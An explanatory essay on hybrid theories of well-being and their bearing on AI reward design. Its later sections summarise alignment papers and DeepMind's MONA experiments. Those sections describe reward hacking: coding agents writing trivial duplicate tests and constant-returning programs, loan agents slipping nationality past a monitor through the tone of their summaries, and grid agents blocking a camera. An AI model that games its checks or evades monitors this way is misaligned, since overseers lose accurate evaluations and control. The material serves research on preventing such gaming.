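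This explains well why the same rose matters more to one person than to another, but it doesn't show that the passer-by gains nothing. It is also unclear what "valuable as pleasures" could mean if the pleasures aren't good for the person who has them. Raz seems to be asking how successful a life is, while Hooker is asking whether Ajay is better off, and a pleasant dream could make Ajay better off without making his life more successful. Raz could also count the nightly drink once Ajay looks forward to it and keeps a bottle in the cupboard, since it would then be part of how he has chosen to live. The dreams are harder to count because Ajay can't pursue them.

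Kagan replies by distinguishing how well a person's *life* is going from how well off the *person* is. If someone's life contains knowledge or achievement that she takes no pleasure in, her life may be going fairly well although she isn't well off. He can therefore agree that the years of the resented relationship and the indifferent golfer's career contained something good, without calling it well-being.

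Whether this works depends on what people have in mind when they judge such cases, and they may not be able to tell. Hooker's character thinks that *she* was better off than she knew, which is a claim about her and not just about her life. Woodard observes that an objector can insist on this reading, and there is no obvious way to settle the dispute. The distinction has a practical consequence even if Kagan is right. On his view, goods that nobody enjoys still have value, so a reward specification that assigns them no reward would track well-being correctly but omit something worth having.

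Adams argues that cases like Ajay's are rarer than they look, because there may be little enjoyment that isn't enjoyment of something excellent. Physical pleasure, he says, is normally enjoyment of healthy life, which he regards as an excellence. Kagan suggests going further and treating every sensory pleasure as enjoyment of the goodness of one's own body. On either proposal, Ajay's pleasure in his drink would count as enjoyment of something good, and the theory could then agree with Hooker that Ajay is better off.

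Neither covers every case. Woodard mentions the pleasure someone might take in counting grains of sand, which isn't a bodily pleasure. Stretching the list of excellent things also weakens the worth condition, which was meant to exclude things, and moves the theory closer to hedonism as more pleasures qualify. If savouring a drink counts as enjoying healthy life, an icicle fanatic who enjoyed his winters could say that he was enjoying the skill of organising a crew and a fleet of trucks.

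### Lauinger on missing desires

Lauinger makes the most thorough attempt to deal with goods that people don't seem to want. His theory starts from a list of basic goods: accomplishment, aesthetic experience, health, friendship, knowledge and pleasure. Each is part of a person's well-being only if she desires it, which for Lauinger means being motivated to bring it about for its own sake. A particular event benefits her if it is an instance of a basic good and satisfies one of her desires. The desire can be general, so a song she has never heard of can benefit her when she hears it, provided she wants aesthetic experience.

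The objection is that health, for example, seems good even for a person who doesn't desire it. Lauinger replies that there are hardly any such people, because nearly everyone has stable, built-in desires for all the basic goods, though they seldom notice them. He infers these desires from patterns in what people do. For example, a man takes the subway to a museum to see beautiful paintings, and later flies to the mountains to see beautiful scenery. It would be odd if these wishes were unrelated, and a standing desire to experience beauty explains both.

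People who seem to lack one of these desires usually turn out, on Lauinger's account, to have it after all:

- An extreme introvert may want friendship but avoid it because friends have hurt her, or because seeing people would upset her routines.
- A severely depressed student may want to accomplish things but stay in bed because everything is painful and he expects to fail.
- A person with anorexia wants to be thin but still healthy, and doesn't see that she is dangerously underweight.

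He concedes one kind of exception, for some severely autistic people who he believes have no appreciable desire for friendship. He argues that they also lack the capacity for it, and that a good can't be part of someone's well-being if she can't engage in it. This is the weakest part of the argument. His main evidence is how severely autistic children behave towards their parents and other children, which is a poor guide to what they want or could come to enjoy. He himself quotes autistic writers who longed for friends while seeming to avoid people.

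The rest of the argument is plausible for most people, though its method makes it hard to refute. Lauinger assumes that everyone has the desires and gives that assumption the benefit of the doubt in each case. Someone who never pursues friendship therefore counts as wanting it, as long as there is a believable explanation of what holds her back.

His theory is consistent with both of Hooker's verdicts. Pleasure is on the list and Ajay wants it, so the drink benefits him. The woman in the resented relationship wanted friendship or love in general, and the relationship gave her that, so it benefited her throughout, even though she didn't want that particular relationship. No other version of joint necessity considered here handles both cases as easily.

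A drawback of Lauinger's view is that its endorsement condition excludes little. If nearly everyone desires every basic good, then nearly every instance of one is good for the person who has it, including instances that she hates. The pupil who dreads each lesson presumably has a built-in desire for knowledge, so learning fractions benefits her too. Lauinger acknowledges that his view is about as close to an objective theory as it could be without being one. It will probably not satisfy people who wanted an endorsement condition because they thought nothing can benefit a person who feels only dislike for it.

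It also separates endorsement from what a rating would normally record. The pupil's one-star rating expresses what she thinks of the lessons, but the attitude that matters on Lauinger's theory is a general desire she may never have noticed. A designer who accepted his theory would have little reason to withhold reward from a worthwhile result just because the recipient disliked it. The dislike would still count against the result as a displeasure, and it might be evidence that the result was less worthwhile than the test suggested.

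## Theories of well-being that do not require both

Theories of well-being can combine worth and endorsement without requiring both. In some theories, each does a person some good alone, and in some of these, they do more good together.

### Wholes that are worth more than their parts

Parfit noticed a mistake in how some hedonists reach their view. They take a rival theory, on which knowledge, rational activity and awareness of beauty are good for people, and imagine someone who has all of these but doesn't enjoy them or want them to continue. Such states seem to do the person no good, so the hedonists conclude that the value lies entirely in the enjoyment.

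The same reasoning would imply that a lock contributes nothing because it is useless without its key. The argument assumes that a whole is worth exactly the sum of what its parts would be worth separately. The British philosopher G. E. Moore had rejected this assumption in 1903 with his principle of *organic unities*, which holds that the value of a whole need not equal that sum. For example, awareness of beauty might do nothing for a person who feels nothing, yet make another person's pleasure worth more.

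Joint necessity is an extreme use of this principle because it gives each part no value without the other. Woodard thinks hybrid theories need only a weaker idea, *holism*, the view that how much one factor adds to a person's good depends on how much of the other is present. A holist can accept that a pleasant dream is good for the dreamer and add that the same amount of pleasure would be better if she took it in something worthwhile.

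Woodard describes a toy theory in which enjoyment adds to well-being even if its object is worthless, and contact with something good adds to it even without enjoyment, but each adds more as the other increases. He uses it to illustrate that a theory can be holist without making either factor necessary, and doesn't claim that the toy theory is true.

### Comparing the structures with numbers

A formula makes the differences easier to see. Let *G* be how worthwhile something is, *E* how strongly a person endorses it, and *W* how much it adds to her well-being:

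$$W = aG + bE + cGE$$

In this formula, *a* is the weight of worth on its own, *b* is the weight of endorsement on its own, and *c* is the weight of the extra value from having both. One more unit of endorsement adds *b* + *cG*, where *G* is the worth of what is endorsed, so if *c* is positive, endorsement does more good when its object is more worthwhile. The formula is an illustration that none of these philosophers proposes. Well-being may not be measurable so precisely, and the factors could combine in more complicated ways.

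A pupil could spend an afternoon on geometry she loves, geometry she is indifferent to, a pointless phone game she loves, or a mildly worthwhile craft kit she mildly likes. In each version of the formula below, the weights add up to 1.

| Version | *a*, *b*, *c* | Geometry she loves (*G* = 0.8, *E* = 0.8) | Geometry that leaves her cold (0.8, 0) | Game she loves (0, 0.8) | Craft kit (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
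| Joint necessity | 0, 0, 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Plain addition | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Holism, both count alone | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Holism, only worth counts alone | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Holism, only endorsement counts alone | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The afternoon of geometry she loves ranks first in every row, so the theories disagree only about the other three afternoons. Under plain addition, those three tie. Under joint necessity, the two one-sided ones do her no good. The first holist version ranks the craft kit above those two but still gives each of them some value.

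Hurka calls theories like those in the last two rows *asymmetrical*. He suggests that John Stuart Mill's account of "higher pleasures" can be read as the last kind. On that reading, poetry doesn't benefit a reader who doesn't enjoy it, any pleasure benefits her somewhat, and pleasure in poetry benefits her most.

### Whether the combination adds anything

Hurka doubts that *c* is above zero. He gives the example of a reader who enjoyed her chocolate but not the poetry, which shows that pleasure as such can't be the ingredient that hybrid theories need. These theories need an attitude that fits its object.

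Hurka argues that fittingness is objective. Pleasure in good poetry is a fitting response whether or not the reader wants to feel it. Unpleasant attitudes can be fitting too, such as shame at one's own malice or regret at failing at something important. Theories that seem to combine an objective factor with a subjective one may therefore combine two objective goods, a worthwhile thing and a fitting attitude towards it. Hurka regards fitting attitudes as a form of virtue, which is a common item on objective lists.

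The formula also gives extra value to fitting shame, if dislike counts as negative endorsement. Suppose a person has a malicious desire with a *G* of −0.8. In the first holist version, she scores −0.32 if she is proud of the desire (*E* = 0.8), −0.20 if she is indifferent and −0.08 if she is ashamed (*E* = −0.8). The shame is unpleasant, but it leaves her better off than indifference would because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A hybrid theorist could say that only pleasant attitudes create extra value, but Hurka sees no good reason to treat the two cases differently.

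If the attitude has to be a fitting one, that affects how to test for an organic unity. The extra value is whatever remains after subtracting what each part is worth alone:

$$cGE = W(\text{both}) - W(\text{worth alone}) - W(\text{attitude alone})$$

To work out how much value the combination of knowledge and enjoyment adds, "attitude alone" has to mean pleasure in knowledge that a person only thinks she has. The pleasure of eating chocolate is the wrong comparison because it was never part of enjoying knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowledge a person enjoys is worth 1.0 to her, knowledge she doesn't enjoy is worth 0.5, and the pleasure of eating chocolate is worth 0.1. Counting the chocolate as "attitude alone" would make the combination seem to add 0.4 (1.0 − 0.5 − 0.1).

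Hurka's example is Aristotle, who may well have enjoyed what he took to be his knowledge of the laws of motion, although his physics was largely false. Hurka thinks this pleasure would have been significantly good because it was fitting. If it was worth 0.4, the combination adds only 0.1. Hurka's example of a golfer who plays purely for money supports the same conclusion. If golf does the man a lot of good even though he has no interest in it, the combination accounts for less of the total value.

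Hurka also compares cases that involve other people. If you are pleased because you believe a friend is happy, her happiness is good and so is your kindly pleasure. He doubts that the truth of your belief adds any further value. He accepts that others may not share this intuition, and that a person's own good might work differently.

The argument about fittingness is stronger than the subtraction, because few people have precise enough intuitions about Aristotle's pleasures to tell 0.1 from zero. Hurka claims only to have weakened the case for hybrid theories, not to have refuted them. His argument counts more against joint necessity than against moderate holism, because it gives each part substantial value on its own.

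### Theories on which either one is enough

Van Weelden (2017), in *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, argues that something is good in itself for a person if she cares about it in the right way, if it has the right kind of value regardless of her attitude, or both. The goods that don't depend on her attitude include close relationships, virtue, achievement, knowledge, autonomy and pleasure.

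For Van Weelden, caring about something means having a stable and lasting desire for it that is part of how the person sees herself. The desire needn't be informed, and its object needn't be worthwhile. This definition would probably exclude the morning craving of Parfit's drug addict, but not the ambitions of the man who spends every winter knocking down icicles. Van Weelden's theory therefore seems to imply that knocking down icicles is good for him. It also seems to imply that knowledge is good for a pupil who rejects it.

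Joint necessity theorists wanted to avoid these two verdicts. Van Weelden accepts them, but he can easily explain why Hooker's nightly drink and resented relationship are good for people. A reader's choice between the theories may depend on which pair of verdicts is harder to believe. Van Weelden could add that the icicles do the man very little good, but he offers no general rule for weighing one kind of good against the other and thinks people have to judge case by case.

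Because of this, the disjunctive theory doesn't correspond to any row of the table. It also differs from a reward rule that takes the higher of two scores, because something that is both worthwhile and cared about can be better than something that is only one of these. The theory allows the same thing to be good and bad for a person at once. For example, a relationship she resents might be good for her because of what it is, and bad because she wants to be free of it.

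The philosophers Steven Wall and David Sobel also think that either factor can be enough, but they draw the line between subjective and objective differently. In *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* (2025), they argue that a theory is subjective because of the role it gives to *warrantless* attitudes, which are attitudes that nothing about the object calls for. Someone who prefers one whisky to another, for example, just likes its taste more and isn't responding to its greater worth. If a theory counts only the attitudes that an object's worth calls for, a person's own tastes have no independent influence on what is good for her. Wall and Sobel therefore agree with Hurka that many so-called hybrids are really objective theories.

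Their own theory, which they call a *robust hybrid*, gives both kinds of value a large role. If a drinker prefers one whisky to another, that whisky is better for her simply because she prefers it. But a violinist's practice can benefit her by developing her talent and her ear, even if she doesn't enjoy it and thinks it's a waste of time.

But Wall and Sobel do require both for a good *life*. They think a life of constant misery isn't good even if it includes great achievements, and a pointless and debased life isn't good however pleasant it is. A designer could apply the same distinction to a tutoring app, allowing some lessons to be useful but dull and others fun but not very useful, as long as each pupil gets enough of both benefits over a term. The designer would have to check this for each pupil, not just for the average across pupils.

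In *Hybrid Goods*, Wall and Sobel (2025) examine single goods that draw on both sources of value, such as friendship. A friend's kindness and humour give the friendship worth, but they don't require you to prefer her to someone equally kind and funny. Likewise, medicine and music may both be worthwhile careers, with neither better than the other. If a student simply prefers music, her preference can make it the better career for her. An outside rater who compared the merits of the two careers would miss this, because the preference isn't evidence of any merit.

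### How much each factor should count

A theory can give worth so much weight that what people like counts for too little. Woodard discusses an example by the philosopher Chris Heathwood, who imagines a hybrid theory on which Miles Davis's music is most worthy of enjoyment and Madonna's is only somewhat worthy. In his example, you want to thank a friend by giving her the best evening you can. She would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert and would mildly enjoy a Miles Davis one. The theory implies that you should send her to hear Miles Davis, and this seems wrong to Heathwood.

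Woodard replies that only some hybrid theories have this result, and those that give priority to enjoyment do not. The formula supports his reply. If Miles Davis has a *G* of 0.9 and an *E* of 0.4, and Madonna has a *G* of 0.3 and an *E* of 0.9, Miles Davis scores higher under joint necessity (0.36 to 0.27), plain addition (0.65 to 0.60) and two of the holist versions. Madonna scores higher when only endorsement counts on its own (0.59 to 0.38).

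This answers the charge that all hybrid theories fail, but a milder version of the problem remains, because any theory that gives worth some weight will sometimes favour something the person likes less. Even in the version where Madonna wins, an evening with a *G* of 1 and an *E* of 0.6 scores 0.60, while one with a *G* of 0 and an *E* of 0.8 scores 0.40.

Wall and Sobel use this to argue against joint necessity. Many people find it plausible that nothing can benefit you unless you value it. It seems just as plausible that nothing can be better for you than something you value more. But anyone who believes in objective worth has to reject the second principle, since otherwise worth could only decide between things you value equally. They then have little reason to insist on the first. A defender of joint necessity could answer that there is a real difference between liking something less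 and not liking it at all, although that hardly proves that an unwanted good is worth nothing.

Woodard also describes a theory by Jennifer Hawkins that combines two subjective factors, a person's informed preferences and how she feels. The balance between them depends on how the person is doing. Hawkins ranks the lives a person might have by how the person would feel in them, then looks for what she calls the "limiting line for affect". Below this line, a person feels so bad that it distorts her judgement, as when a severely depressed person believes that everything in her life is worthless. Feeling better has priority below the line, and informed preferences have priority above it.

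No fixed values of *a*, *b* and *c* can reproduce this, because the priorities switch at the line. The theory is holist, since the value of satisfying a preference depends on the person's mood, but it doesn't make either factor necessary.

Hawkins's theory also suggests that the same rating can deserve different weights. A severely depressed person might give five stars to a chatbot that agrees with her that nothing is worth doing. On this theory, relieving her depression would matter more than giving her the reply she prefers. A developer would find this difficult to apply, because he can't tell from a star rating whether the user is in such a condition.

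### From a person's good to a reward

Even a designer certain that one of these theories was true couldn't simply copy its structure into a reward, because the theories are about worth and endorsement, and a training algorithm has only imperfect signals of each.

Measurement error can change the right weights. Suppose a pupil's benefit is the sum of learning and endorsement, and the two matter equally. Suppose also that ratings measure endorsement perfectly, but only half of the variation in exam scores reflects learning. If the scores follow a bell curve, only half of a pupil's lead over the average is likely to reflect learning. If ratings and exam scores are also unrelated, the best estimate of each pupil's benefit gives the exam score half as much weight as the rating.

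The risk of gaming can be a reason to change a reward rule's structure as well as its weights. A designer may believe that either factor is enough for a benefit and still require both signals, because two signals are usually harder to fake than one. The disjunctive theory doesn't justify a rule that rewards either signal alone. In the earlier worked example, such a rule rewarded more bad outcomes than good ones. Conversely, someone who believes both factors are necessary for a benefit might reward a computer-checked proof that nobody has read, in the hope that mathematicians will come to value it later.

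These theories also concern one person's good at a time. An assistant that helps a landlord write a threatening letter may get him what he wants while seriously harming his tenant. To deal with this, a designer needs a view about how to treat other people, which no theory of the landlord's well-being can supply.

### How alignment papers use these ideas

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values. Three recent alignment papers use ideas about well-being, but none turns a theory of well-being directly into a reward.

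Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating people's preferences as the target of alignment. They distinguish three things that the word "preference" can mean:

- *Elicited preferences* are whatever answers people give during training.
- *Welfare preferences* concern only what is good for the person who has them.
- *All-things-considered preferences* also take account of moral and social considerations.

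In their example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting these answers equally might be a reasonable way to promote the users' immediate welfare, but it is a poor way to decide what the model should do because it ignores the copyright holders. The team suggests giving the copyright holders a veto.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also separate the procedure an AI system uses from the standard people should use to judge the result. In their view, elicited preferences are usually just information about what matters. A designer can therefore choose a reward rule because it works well in practice, without believing that its formula describes what is good for anyone.

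They doubt that a single number can represent all of a person's values, and this doubt also applies to any formula like the one for *W*. They accept a single number in narrow settings where people readily trade one value against another, such as correctness against verbosity in help with maths homework. They propose judging a general-purpose assistant by its role, so that it should behave as a good assistant would. When a choice is hard and the options seem incomparable, a good assistant helps the person understand the options and leaves the decision to her. This fits the case of Wall and Sobel's student. Music can be the better career for her because she prefers it, but only if the preference is her own.

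In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They add a fourth family, *perfectionism*, to Parfit's three families of theory. Perfectionism is the view that a good life consists in developing and exercising human capacities such as courage, compassion and practical wisdom. They do not choose between the four but suggest that the elements support one another, with virtues helping people achieve worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness.

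This is a reasonable starting point for research, but it leaves the hard cases unresolved. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions of flourishing don't reliably go together, and that people trade them off differently across cultures and stages of life. A system that has to choose between a pupil's enjoyment and her learning can't make that choice from a list of four theories. They argue that users and communities should choose the goals themselves. A user could authorise an assistant to hold her to a long-term aim even when she would rather have a quick answer. This is different from a company deciding for her that she ought to learn.

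They note that existing tests of whether a model supports flourishing mostly consist of single questions and answers, and they call for studies that follow people over time. Because such studies are slow, they also propose short-term signs of long-term benefit, such as changes in a person's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, or whether the user finishes a task while also learning to do it alone next time. A tutoring app could measure that learning by giving pupils a similar problem a week later without help. These measures would still be proxies, and a system could learn to make people *feel* competent without teaching them much.

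The third paper puts outcomes firmly ahead of approval. In the workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that developers should judge a business plan by whether it produces a business and medical advice by whether it improves health. They point out that an outcome measure, unlike a rater, "cannot be flattered". Coding models have gamed such measures in other ways, and Kazeev and Phan accept that this is an open problem.

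People's attitudes still matter in Kazeev and Phan's proposal, because the user's goal determines which outcome counts. Educational advice could aim at higher earnings or greater autonomy, and they leave that choice to the people concerned. They want AI systems to meet a fixed minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, and to adapt to different values above that minimum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support negotiating standards among everyone affected, but Kazeev and Phan object that people who tolerate bribery or deception might negotiate standards that permit them.

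Kazeev and Phan also see a danger in their own emphasis on outcomes. Exaggerating how well a treatment works can make a patient more likely to keep taking it, and exaggerating a runner's talent can get her through months of marathon training. A system rewarded for outcomes would learn to tell such lies. Requiring approval as well wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the runner finishes the race, is delighted with her coach, and may well be better off on every theory in the table. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a constraint that better outcomes cannot override. The system may choose what to emphasise, but it may not tell the runner anything it represents as false.

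## Approving actions by their expected consequences

The rules discussed so far score a finished piece of work, such as a reply or a program. When an agent works in several steps, an early step can make a later score easier to fake. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests can write easy ones, then write a poor program that passes them. A reviewer who looks at each step separately may find little to object to, since an easy test can still be correct.

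In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed combining outcomes and approval in a way that removes the reward for this kind of preparation. They called the method "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent earns the immediate outcome reward plus an overseer's approval of the action, which is based on the action's likely consequences. Later rewards don't affect how training treats that action, so only the overseer's approval accounts for its longer-term consequences.

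### How later rewards reach earlier actions

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a<sub>t</sub>* that maximises the current reward plus all the rewards expected to follow:

$$r(s_t,a_t) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA replaces the second part with approval:

$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t) \;+\; r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

- *s<sub>t</sub>* is the situation at step *t*, and *T* is the last step.
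- *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. (It is unrelated to the exponent in the earlier formula for adjusting weights.)
- *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate outcome reward, which is often zero until the task is finished.
- *r<sup>A</sup>* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Suppose the coding agent earns one score for its tests and a second for the share of those tests that its program passes. With invented numbers, and *γ* at 1, its two options might look like this:

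| Tests | Score for the tests | Later score for the program | What ordinary training maximises at the first step | What MONA maximises at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.07 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.07 |

Ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests because they lead to a higher score later, whereas MONA reinforces the thorough ones. Under MONA, the program's score still trains the agent to write programs, but it no longer affects which tests the agent writes. Both methods can use the same scores, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising the trick.

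Farquhar and colleagues express this in terms of *control incentives*. An agent has an incentive to control something if influencing it could raise the quantity that training maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while MONA limits this incentive to the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval.

The agent therefore still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. MONA addresses only *multi-step* gaming, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the high reward. It does not prevent flattering replies, which need only one step. RLHF for chatbots usually scores one reply at a time, so it already works much like MONA. The two approaches differ more for agents that carry out long tasks.

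### Christiano's approval-directed agents

MONA develops an idea that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he imagines an agent, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Christiano thought an approval-directed agent would fail less severely than one that pursues a goal. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from its users. If the overseer of an approval-directed agent is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent will probably just do mediocre work.

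How Hugh rates risky actions strongly affects which risks Arthur takes. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh should penalise risks that were unreasonable beforehand, give a very bad rating to crossing a bridge that collapses, or both. If that rating were −1,000, the expected rating of crossing would be about −9, and Arthur would take the detour.

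This design has a drawback, which MONA inherits. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the less able one limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if they are not. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by giving Hugh more time, assistants and computing power. Hugh could also judge smaller decisions, such as which lines of play to explore.

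### A coding agent that writes its own tests

The first of the team's three experiments was a real version of the coding example. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and the dataset had 1,149 short Python problems, 649 of them for training. The team told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

For each problem, the agent wrote ten tests and then a program. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length, and it counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. The team trained the agent ten times with each method.

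After about 500 training steps, the agents with ordinary training were gaming the reward heavily. On a problem that asked for a sorted list, one agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Leaving out Python's sorting function saved eight characters, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. Later, the agents settled on programs that always returned the same value.

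These agents earned more reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did badly on high-quality tests that weren't used in training, while the MONA agents' programs did much better. MONA would have looked like the worse method if judged by training reward alone.

The result depends partly on the grader. In episode 43 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan pointed out to Lindner, a member of the team, that trivial tests can be perfectly correct, so a grader that scored only correctness would rate them as highly as thorough ones. Lindner thinks the grader also gave slightly higher scores to thorough tests, as a person probably would, and that the model did not tend to write trivial tests anyway. MONA removes the extra reward for preparing a trick, but it still needs an overseer that rates the honest step higher or an agent that already tends to take it.

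The agents also sometimes cheated in a single step, by writing a program that recognised the test inputs. The length penalty, rather than MONA, discouraged this.

### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the same model decided on applications for a $5,000 loan. It first summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. The team wanted decisions that did not depend on nationality, so a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary.

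The team generated the data so that ignoring nationality would cost the agent reward. The "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected. It matched whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses only 70% of the time. A decision earned 1 if it matched the label and −1 if it didn't, so an agent that relied on income and expenses could average at most:

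$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

Over five runs with each method, MONA got roughly this score, while ordinary training exceeded it. Both kinds of agent almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalty. The team then changed only the nationality on each application, keeping the label the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, which showed that nationality was affecting their decisions, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

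The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through tone. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low in its summary. When she was English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. MONA gave the agent no reward for slanting the summary this way, because the benefit came only with the later decision.

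MONA also gave no reward for a *useful* summary, so it is a little surprising that the later decisions were as good as they were. Lindner attributes this to the applications being short and the summaries having no length limit, so the agent could repeat most of the facts. With long documents and short summaries, the overseer would probably also have to approve of including the right information.

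### Camera Dropbox

The third experiment used the grid world in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. The agent has up to 50 moves on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that leaves the camera unblocked can score just under 1. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole and score nearly 2.

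Here, the immediate reward did not account for the future, so the team had to add approval. They computed an expert policy that would push in exactly one box, then set the approval for each action according to how well this policy would perform from the resulting position. Blocking the camera brings the expert policy no closer to finishing its task, so this action gets no extra approval.

Heath reports that in the team's released data, ordinary training usually ended in gaming, while MONA with this perfect approval never did and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. When the team started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the trick. This is evidence that MONA changes which behaviour is rewarded in training and doesn't work only by keeping agents from discovering the trick.

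The grid world was simple enough for the team to vary how many steps of future reward counted in training. As this number grew, agents began to block the camera from more starting positions. Blocking the camera became worth learning once the number was large enough to link it to the reward from the second box. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents learned to do it only when training counted rewards from further ahead.

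The team then added random noise to the approval. Agents needed to look further ahead to do the job well, but Lindner estimated that they still did it without gaming when they looked roughly 5 to 15 steps ahead. Very noisy approval led to more gaming than no approval, although agents without approval needed to look further ahead before they could do the job.

Lindner told Filan that systematic bias could be worse than random noise, particularly if it favoured actions that prepare a trick. He doubts that it usually would, but the experiment doesn't test this.

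Looking further ahead doesn't always help, even when no trick is involved. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, while another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the first path, which totals 91. An agent that counts the first two rewards compares −9 with 9 and takes the second path, which totals −91. Farquhar and colleagues use an example like this to show why they cannot prove that a shorter horizon is always safer or that a longer one is always more capable.

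### Good plans that the overseer cannot foresee

MONA's main drawback is that the same arithmetic that avoids a false acceptance can also cause a false rejection. Suppose the low-scoring first step in the table of tests had been a brilliant idea that the grader didn't understand, and the later score of 0.95 had been fully deserved. The numbers would be the same, so MONA would again reinforce the other option.

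Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn with their method, MONA, because its benefits surprised human experts. Losing such moves is a bad trade in Go, where the rules define winning exactly, but it may be worthwhile where the reward is unreliable, since a high-scoring plan that experts don't understand could be either a discovery or a way of exploiting flaws in the reward.

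Filan, who follows computer Go closely, is less sure about this example. He points out that Lee Sedol thought hard about the move and did not treat it as a blunder. An amateur would probably have ruled the move out, but a top professional might not have. Filan thinks some of the opening moves that Go programs introduced are better examples, because their value becomes clear only several moves later. He suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass that player.

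Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to collect after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, suppose an expert would collect a reward of 0.6 after one opening and 0.8 after another, but always plays the first out of habit. An agent that copied the expert would get 0.6, whereas a MONA agent would compare the two openings and choose the second. The proof depends on the approval being accurate, and an expert who habitually chooses the worse opening may not judge the two accurately.

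Lindner makes a less formal version of the argument. He often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it himself. An agent trained on his approval could therefore become better at proposing research than he is. How much better depends on the gap between what people can recognise and what they can invent. That gap is probably wide for research proposals and narrower for plans that unfold over years.

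The trade-off also depends on the length of a step, such as whether the overseer judges the agent's work after an hour or a day. A longer step gives the agent more freedom to find a good approach, but also more room for a trick within the step, where MONA offers no protection. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps short enough that the overseer can judge them accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within one.

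They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could still detect most gaming and correct the reward, and they advised better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, well-disguised failures would be intolerable and the developer didn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

### When approval depends on results

An overseer who struggles to predict consequences might be tempted to wait and see what happens. But if approval depends on what the action actually achieved, later rewards affect the action again. In the extreme case, the overseer lets the agent finish the task and sets the approval equal to everything it earned afterwards:

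$$r^{A}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

Putting this into MONA's objective gives the ordinary objective, including its incentive to prepare tricks. Between pure prediction and this extreme, Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways of setting approval, which the table lists roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer sets approval | Main drawback |
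|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | Rejects plans that she couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Rejects plans whose point she can't see |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a trick |
| Finishes the task herself, for real or in a simulation, and uses the result | The agent may steer her into completing a trick without realising it |
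| Has the agent finish the task in a simulation | The agent can learn any trick that works in the simulation |
| Has the agent finish the task in the real world | Same incentives as ordinary training |

The team expects the second option will often be the right one, and used it in the two language-model experiments. It gives the agent more freedom than the first, because judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out.

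A further loan experiment shows how easily the problem returns. The team gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, had that copy make the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as approval, instead of judging the summary directly. Because the copy wasn't learning, it couldn't develop a shared code with the agent. But the agent learned to slant its summaries in ways that already influenced the copy's decisions, and nationality affected the decisions again.

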